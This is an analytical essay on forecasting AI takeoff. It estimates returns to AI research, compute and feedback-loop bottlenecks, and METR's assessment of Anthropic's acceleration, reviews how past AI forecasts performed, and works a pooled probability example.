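Growth in AI software has been fairly steady while the number of researchers has risen. In the equation, this happens when the extra effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so that β times the growth rate of *A* equals λ times the growth rate of *E*. Rearranging gives

*r* = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research effort

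If software efficiency triples in a year while research effort doubles, *r* is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. The causal model therefore includes a base rate, whose reference class is past research by humans. The forecaster assumes that research by AI will show similar returns.

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that sustaining the same rate of progress took more and more research in fields including computer chips, agriculture and drug development. This means that β is above zero, but it doesn't settle whether *r* is above 1, because the number of human researchers grows slowly, whereas an automated workforce would grow with every improvement in software.

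In a Forethought report, Eth and Davidson collected evidence on how fast AI software improves. Estimates of the time for training efficiency to double were 9 and 16 months for image recognition, 4 and 6 months for translation, and 8 months for language models. The cost of running language models halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for efficiency in both training and running models, and concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

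Among the classes of algorithm studied outside AI, nearly half hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. Language models are the closest match to the systems that would automate research, but people study them partly because they have advanced quickly. A forecaster who wants to correct for this selection could shrink the estimate for AI towards the record of other fields.

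In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) made a new estimate in October and compared it with earlier ones by Forethought, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Several | Not given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
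| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running current models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The central estimates lie on both sides of 1, and every range includes 1 except Ho and Whitfill's for language models. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether a fully automated research loop would accelerate.

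Much of the uncertainty comes from the growth of software efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list published estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Tadepalli puts the growth of research staff at about 2.4 times a year. Dividing each estimate by that one figure gives very different values of *r*:

| Measure of software progress | Growth per year | Implied *r* |
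|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.5 |
| Initial training, largest models | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Initial training, a widely used earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.3 |
| All stages of development | 10 times | 2.7 |

Chan and colleagues describe other errors that could make estimates of *r* too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly during the same years, so some apparent software progress may have depended on it, which would make the estimates too high. Many estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, and the result depends on which neighbouring fields they included. Most studies measure the computing power needed to train AI, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to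 use it.

### The jump at the start

Automation would also increase research effort all at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in tests that gave them up to eight hours of research work. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, and the first ones might need far more.

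Forethought's rough guess is that the extra researchers would cut software's doubling time from six months to one or two. If it fell to a month and a half, software would be about 42 times as good after a year, even with λ−β at −0.2, which makes progress start slowing immediately. At the old rate, that improvement would have taken about two years and eight months. So fast progress for a year doesn't require *r* to be above 1.

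Davidson and Houlden built their 2025 model of a software intelligence explosion around this point. Knowing whether *r* exceeds 1 isn't enough to estimate how much AI progress the explosion would compress, so the model combines the initial speed-up, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. They guessed a probability of about 60% that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years.

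The limits to software improvement matter because they cap how fast progress can get. With λ−β at 0.39, software has to become about 370 times as good before progress is ten times as fast, and with λ−β at 0.2, it has to become 100,000 times as good. Nobody knows how much software can improve before it reaches its limits, but if it could improve only 1,000-fold, progress would peak at about 15 times the initial pace in the first case and 4 times in the second.

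### Compute, data and the remaining tasks

The basic equation includes only labour in research effort, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

Suppose the two matter equally, as in Cotra's arithmetic, so that

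*E* = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

Labour and compute have both been growing by a factor of two to three or more each year, so the historical estimate of *r* reflects growth in both. If compute stays fixed while labour doubles, effort rises by only 41%. The return to labour alone is half the original *r*, so an *r* of 1.39 becomes 0.69, and growth slows. Growth would accelerate only if labour's exponent were above 1/1.39, or 0.72.

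Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which might remove the bottleneck, depending on how large experiments have to be. If small ones are enough, a company can run more of them as software improves. But the same improvements increase the effective size of the best models. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to these models, the growth uses up the efficiency gains and the number of experiments stays the same.

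Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to use changes in the relative prices of research labour and experimental compute to measure how well labour can substitute for compute. According to Tadepalli, their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Chan and colleagues read this evidence as ruling out an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the best models. But they note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments.

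Software improvements may also need more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and software quality. Better software then raises capability only until software quality matches the available compute. They cite evidence that software progress so far has helped large models much more than small ones. This may be a permanent feature of AI, or it may only reflect what researchers looked for while their compute was growing. In the second case, AI researchers with fixed compute could look for other kinds of improvement.

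Tasks that AI can't do could also limit overall progress. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if it reduces that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Companies could mistake it for the beginning of an explosion, because the two would look the same at first.

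Data may limit some abilities more than others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that work, and AI research also gives fairly quick feedback. Biology often requires slow and costly physical experiments, so progress there may lag.

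### The time round the loop

The growth equation assumes that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company has to test an idea, build it into a new system and start using that system. Training runs can take three months or more. Toby Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if capability increases without limit as the loop repeats and the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on add up to two years. But if they are 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, however much each new system improves on the last.

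If the generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of generations can fit into any finite period. Each makes a finite improvement, so the total improvement is also finite. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that companies could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Li and colleagues found the same effect in a different model, where any fixed delay prevented growth from reaching infinity.

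For example, suppose *g* is 1 per year and λ−β is 0.5, so the original equation reaches infinity after two years. Now suppose improvements take effect only at the end of each trip round the loop, and during each trip software improves at the speed set at the start of that trip. The table shows software quality as a multiple of its starting level.

| Time since full automation | No delay | 3-month loop | 6-month loop |
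|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 18 months | 16 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 2 years | Infinite | 18 | 8.8 |
| 3 years | – | 1,690 | 72 |

Ord's result therefore rules out an infinite rate of progress but not a fast takeoff. If each loop takes three months, software still becomes almost a hundred times as good in the third year alone. A forecaster interested in the first year should focus more on how many loops fit into that year and how much each one adds than on the date when progress would become infinite.

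The generation time also depends on what the AI is improving. Training a new model may take months, but Ord notes that AI could also adjust an existing model or improve the software around it, which may take much less time. Chan and colleagues suggest that more efficient training could also shorten the long training loop. Neither they nor Ord can say how much these methods would help.

### Models with more stages

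The basic equation starts at full automation, so it can't predict when automation will arrive or how progress will change on the way there. The AI Futures Model covers this earlier period too, in three stages:

1. AI automates coding. The model uses the length of task that AI can complete to forecast when this will happen.
2. AI automates research taste, which is the skill of choosing promising experiments and learning from their results. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher.
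3. AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of what is possible. Progress accelerates if research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

This structure separates factors, such as coding speed and research taste, that the basic equation combines in *E*. A coding agent that works a thousand times as fast doesn't remove the need for experiments, but an AI with better taste can learn more from each one. The extra detail also requires extra assumptions. Forecasters can compare the first stage with current data, which has already shown measurable errors in its early predictions. Nobody has yet observed the third stage.

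The basic equation implies, implausibly, that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than one of the field's best researchers. Tadepalli's model instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Neither can replace the other. If AI is efficient but can't do some of the tasks, humans still have to do them, and this slows the rest of the research. Greater capability without greater efficiency only spreads the same limited amount of AI labour over more tasks.

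Each therefore has its own *r*, and growth accelerates in the long run only if both are above 1. Tadepalli's estimate for efficiency is the 1.07 in the table of returns. For capability, the calculation starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, and has four steps:

1. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.
2. Software accounts for an estimated 46% of that growth, and compute for the rest.
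3. If long tasks are as common in AI research as in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans can still do.
4. As the human share shrinks, it holds back the rest of the research less. Comparing the speed of this change with the growth in research staff gives an *r* of 3.45.

So efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence, and growth accelerated in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the ranges are rough and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. The simulation is more useful for showing what to measure. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth accelerates, while knowing the growth rate of the time horizon would remove almost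 none. New results on long tasks should therefore change this forecast very little.

### The sceptical calculation

Another way to assess the loop is to measure its current strength. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much research effort rises when capability does. If the product is above 1, the loop can accelerate progress without more people or chips, but if it is below 1, progress from the loop alone fades.

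They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation goes as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.
2. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.
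4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by spring 2026. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point.

By this calculation the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true strength would be lower.

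Ramez Naam, a technology writer who foresaw the rapid fall in the cost of solar power, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he refers to the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive figures for AI use correspond to much smaller gains in progress, and that companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the pace of progress.

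If the strength is a tenth to a fifth and the other values in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation stay the same, AI would have multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points, instead of by four. This smaller gain is plausible, because engineers' own estimates may be too high and writing code is only part of research.

METR's October report on Anthropic, published after Naam's article, suggests a somewhat stronger loop. If AI has raised the overall pace to 1.7 times the historical one, Cotra's reasoning implies that algorithms are improving about 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast. Treating this as the gain in research effort over the same 16 points gives 3 to 6% per point, which would make the loop three to five times too weak. The comparison is rough because the report covers newer models and its estimate is uncertain. Still, this result is closer to Naam's than the result from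 the engineers' survey is. The report counts against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration.

The full-automation model gives a strength of 1.39, about 7 to 14 times Naam's estimates. Diminishing returns explain little of this gap, because the return to research is 1.39 in Chan and colleagues' work and 1 in Cunningham and colleagues'. The gap comes mostly from how much research effort rises when software improves. In the full-automation model, doubling software quality doubles research effort. Today the increase is much smaller, because humans still do much of the work and AI speeds up only some of it.

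Naam could therefore be right about today's loop while Chan and colleagues are right about a fully automated one. Forecasting takeoff requires estimating how quickly today's loop would become fully automated. Naam's calculation is strong evidence that an explosion is not already under way, but weaker evidence about what would happen after AI took over the remaining tasks. But the assumption that effort would then double whenever software quality doubles leaves out experimental compute, which could keep the fully automated loop weak too.

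The calculation from past gains also averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Suppose the whole fourfold increase had come during the last 8 of the 16 points. Each of those points would then have raised research effort by 19%, above the 15% threshold, even though the average across all 16 was 9%. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests a recent change. But this compute is also an input to research. If progress rises by less than its combined inputs, the return to research is falling, as Naam argues.

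A loop that can't sustain itself may still speed up progress considerably while companies keep adding researchers and chips. If the loop has strength *S*, each unit of progress from these outside inputs produces *S* more units, which produce another *S*², and so on. If *S* stays constant, growth eventually settles at 1/(1 − *S*) times the rate that outside inputs alone would give. With Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2, growth is 11 to 25% faster. At 0.56, the strength implied by the engineers' survey, it is 2.3 times as fast, and at 0.9 it is ten times as fast. Takeoff could therefore be well advanced before *S* reached 1, the threshold at which the loop sustains itself.

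## How base rates, trends and models have performed on AI so far

Many forecasts of AI progress have already resolved. They covered benchmark scores, company revenue, the length of tasks AI can complete and, most recently, how much AI is speeding up AI research. Some forecasters relied on judgment, others extended trends, and one group used a detailed causal model.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 questions to resolve. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI later achieved.

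| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less. They gave the four outcomes probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the results would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than expected, which probably contributed to all four. If the outcomes were so closely related that they should count as a single piece of evidence, the results would favour the experts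 by only about 3 to 1.

The experts may also have done better because they were more optimistic about technology in general. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Across the resolved questions, experts working in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters.

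These opposite errors make it hard to justify one correction for all new technologies. Raising every estimate to allow for underestimated progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made the green technology forecasts worse.

### Trends and "no change"

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

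The comparison covers all topics, and many of the questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, for which the two rules give similar answers. The rules differ much more on AI, where benchmark scores were rising quickly. Predicting no change would have meant expecting scores to stay at their 2022 levels, but they rose further than most participants thought likely.

A base rate that ignores AI's improvement at mathematics does little better. If we count each year from 1957 to 2022 as a failed attempt to build an AI that could win Olympiad gold, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 3/70, or about 4%, of success by the end of 2025. That is close to the superforecasters' 2.3%.

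The tournament therefore provides some evidence that trends work better than static base rates for forecasting AI. It provides no evidence that causal models work better still, because the researchers compared people's forecasts with two simple rules and not with a model of what drives AI progress.

### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents read its newsletter or followed it on social media. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, so the group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the outcomes.

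| Quantity | Latest value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
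| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was closer than "no change" on every benchmark and on revenue. On public concern, "no change" was much closer.

Respondents who underestimated Cybench scores had often argued that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, because these would attract scrutiny. This reasoning about the specific case was plausible, but it made the forecasts worse.

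Forecasters revised their FrontierMath predictions sharply upward after one striking result, and the revision made them more accurate. Soon after the benchmark came out, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% above.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so respondents judged their uncertainty fairly well. For revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

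Part of the revenue error came from old data. The survey's starting figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by December the total for OpenAI and Anthropic was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the newer figure, while revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

Projecting each company's revenue separately would have worked better. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Applying those rates to their starting revenues of $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion gives a total of $25 billion to $31 billion, which is near the outcome. Growth in the total sped up because the faster-growing company became a larger part of it, even if neither company's growth rate changed. This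 calculation benefits from hindsight about the two rates, but it shows that an aggregate can accelerate without any feedback loop.

### The length of tasks

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after timing people with relevant expertise on the same tasks as AI. The best models then had a horizon of about an hour, and METR estimated that it doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Extending the old trend therefore gave an underestimate, about a quarter of the 27-hour figure.

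A forecaster who allowed for a steeper trend came closer. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a January forecast of the horizon at the end of the year. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40.

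The January forecast already seemed much too low by March. METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for a model released in February, and Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. November's figure of 27 hours is much nearer to the January forecast than to Cotra's March guess. But METR obtained it with new and harder tasks, so it doesn't show which forecast was better. The February estimate had a 95% range of 5 to 66 hours, and scoring forecasts against such an uncertain measurement can reveal only large errors.

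One prediction based on a causal argument has not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reason was that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and that share could not keep growing as fast once it was large. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold growth a year, but the prediction has another year to run.

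These trends describe tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require a kind of judgment that AI research needs.

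*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

A constant gap of that size would delay takeoff without making it slower. If the horizon on real work were 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but grew at the same rate, it would trail by about five doublings, or a year and a half. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A widening gap would matter more, because benchmarks would then overstate the speed of progress as well as its level. But four months of data from one company are not enough to show that the gap is widening.

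### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models came closer to measuring takeoff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

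The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make 1.4 an underestimate. The lower figure also fits nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic gained from reasoning models about a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models led the field after its acceleration in 2024, so a combined baseline already includes much of the gain from reasoning models.

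Mowshowitz notes that an earlier calculation gave about 1.7 and that recent internal models, which outsiders can't test, raised the estimate to 1.9. METR's interpretation also depends on evidence that Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors, and METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

### How much of it AI caused

METR's reasons for attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI are redacted. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to Lorica, but they think other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

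Compute for experiments may still have contributed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), the argument is that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. The article uses a model in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both grow by the same extra factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. The correction also reduces the implied speed-up in labour. Doubling software progress through labour alone would require 3.5 times as much labour, but only twice as much if research compute also doubled.

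AI may still be the indirect cause, if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made compute more useful. The difference still matters for takeoff, because a company can run more copies of its software immediately but has to wait for chips.

The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for the speed-up caused by AI therefore depends on two uncertain numbers, the overall pace (2) and AI's share (0.8). Raising the first to the power of the second reproduces the figure, because 2^0.8 is 1.74. The table applies the same formula to other values.

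| Overall pace | AI's share is 80% | AI's share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 (METR's upper figure) | 2.4 | 1.6 |

Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. That forecast looks badly wrong compared with METR's central estimate, but about right compared with the figure for all developers.

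A second line of evidence comes from Anthropic's staff, who informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of progress would require a speed-up of about 10 times, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, and notes that the two numbers match well. But staff reports are a weak check. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Previous METR research had also found that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get.

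The newest models may also have caused a one-off jump in capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, improved so much on earlier models because it belonged to a larger class of model, in which case progress might later slow again. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump alone does not fit the data, so the larger model does not explain all of the acceleration.

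### The error in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which simulates the automation of coding and then of research taste, has had the clearest recent test of any causal model. If METR's report is right, the August forecast by Lifland and colleagues, which gave the reported outcome less than a 4% chance, was badly wrong within three months, even though the model included the feedback loop that was supposed to produce the acceleration.

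The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, did better on this measure, because a speed-up of 1.7 came about five months earlier than in the scenario. But by Naam's comparison, it implied task horizons more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google, so its accuracy depends heavily on the measure used.

Lifland and colleagues considered whether the model had the wrong parameters or the wrong structure, but reached no strong conclusion. In the simulations that did match METR's estimate, AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. AI may therefore have become better at choosing experiments than the forecasters realised. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that AI may have sped up coding more than expected. Or METR's estimate may be too high, in which case the model may need little correction.

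The group then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the trend in staff's reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
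| Keep only the model's simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The trend methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, and most still give dates in 2027. But they all rely on recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they drew on five separate sources.

The last method discards more than 96% of the simulations in the most aggressive August forecast and relies on the few that remain, even though the mismatch might be a reason to doubt the whole model. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model and thought that some other account of AI research would have given the November result a 30% chance. The model gave that result at most a 4% chance, so the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to at most about 55%. The forecaster should then base only part of the new forecast on the filtered simulations.

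The filtered date also depends on which data the forecaster matches. When Lifland and colleagues required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, the predicted arrival moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

### The direction of the errors

| Method | What it predicted | Horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' judgment | Four AI outcomes | Up to 3 years | Much too slow |
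| Domain experts' judgment | Four AI outcomes | Up to 3 years | Too slow |
| Both groups' judgment | Green technology | About 2 years | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey | Five AI benchmarks | 1 year | Two close, two too slow, one too fast |
| AI Digest survey | AI revenue | 1 year | Too slow by almost half |
| Extended seven-month doubling | Length of tasks | 20 months | Too slow by a factor of almost 4 |
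| Cotra's steeper trend | Length of tasks | 1 year | Close so far, on different tasks |
| AI Futures Model | Speed-up caused by AI | 3 months | Too slow, if METR is right |

Most errors in AI forecasts are in the same direction, but they are probably not independent. Reasoning models, introduced in 2024, probably caused several of the errors, because these models raised benchmark scores, lengthened the tasks that AI could complete and helped to increase revenue.

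The table also gives only limited support for using trends. They did better than the assumption of no change, but extending an old growth rate gave answers that were too low when growth sped up. A causal model should do better in that situation, but there is little evidence of this in practice. The one causal model with a clear test also underestimated the acceleration, and the slowdown in task length predicted by a causal argument has not yet happened.

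### From short-run accuracy to takeoff

So far, accurate forecasters don't appear to favor one view of takeoff, which would have been some evidence for that view. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later.

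These results can't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant. The tournament had only 38 resolved questions, and its most and least accurate groups differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, so a real relationship would have been hard to detect. But a weak relationship would not be surprising, because two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether high scores mean that AI can do research, or whether automated research would run out of compute.

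Some tournament questions that resolve in 2030 are more relevant. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. A positive answer would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a negative one would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

Measurements of AI research can provide evidence sooner. Davidson splits the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks METR's report shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The evidence on the second is weaker, since a doubled pace rules out severe compute bottlenecks today but not bottlenecks that appear later. He therefore greatly revised his forecast of when AI research will be automated, and moderately revised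 his estimate of whether progress would then accelerate towards superintelligence.

Davidson adds that sceptics who doubt AI's contribution should raise their estimate of the third link instead, because something must explain the faster progress. By Tadepalli's argument, the explanation could instead be research compute. If Anthropic greatly increased it, total effort rose for a reason outside the loop, and none of the three links has to be stronger than before.

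The next year of data should help show whether the gain was a one-off or is compounding, though perhaps not decisively. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the company will make as much progress in the next year as it would have made in two years at the old rate. If the pace instead doubles again over the year, rising smoothly from two to four times the old rate, it will make about 2.9 years' worth. METR's interval for the past year extended nearly 50% above its central estimate. With the same relative uncertainty, an estimate of two years' worth would have an upper limit of about 2.9, so capability scores alone might not distinguish the two cases.

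## A worked takeoff forecast with explicit weights

The example below combines the evidence available now to estimate the chance that the year after AI fully automates AI research brings at least five years of progress at the 2020–2024 pace. A takeoff that meets this threshold counts as fast.

Progress here means gains in software efficiency. Forethought put the doubling time at about six months, so five years of progress is ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement. The question is conditional on full automation, so it concerns how fast progress would then be, not when automation will happen.

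The example starts with two illustrative inputs:

- **A base rate of 10%.** Nobody has published one for this question. AI Impacts found large jumps in 32% of its technological trends, which would imply a true rate of about 10% if its search was four times as likely to pick up a trend with a jump. But a jump is not the same as an acceleration.
- **A model output of 50%.** Interpolating on a logarithmic scale between Davidson and Houlden's 60% for more than three years of progress in one and their 20% for more than ten gives 43% for five years.

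### Pooling the two probabilities

The simplest method is to average the final probabilities. With equal weights, a linear pool gives 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. Averaging the log-odds gives 25%, because the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1, and their geometric mean is 1 to 3. With the published 43% in place of 50%, the results are 27% and 22%.

The linear pool fits this case better than averaging log-odds, because the sources rest on rival claims. Either AI research will behave like earlier technologies, or automation will remove what held those technologies back. Averaging log-odds would be a better fit if two people had made their estimates from the same papers.

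### Treating the base rate as a prior

The forecaster can instead start from the base rate and update it on what is known about AI. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the evidence is four times as likely when takeoff will be fast as when it won't, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

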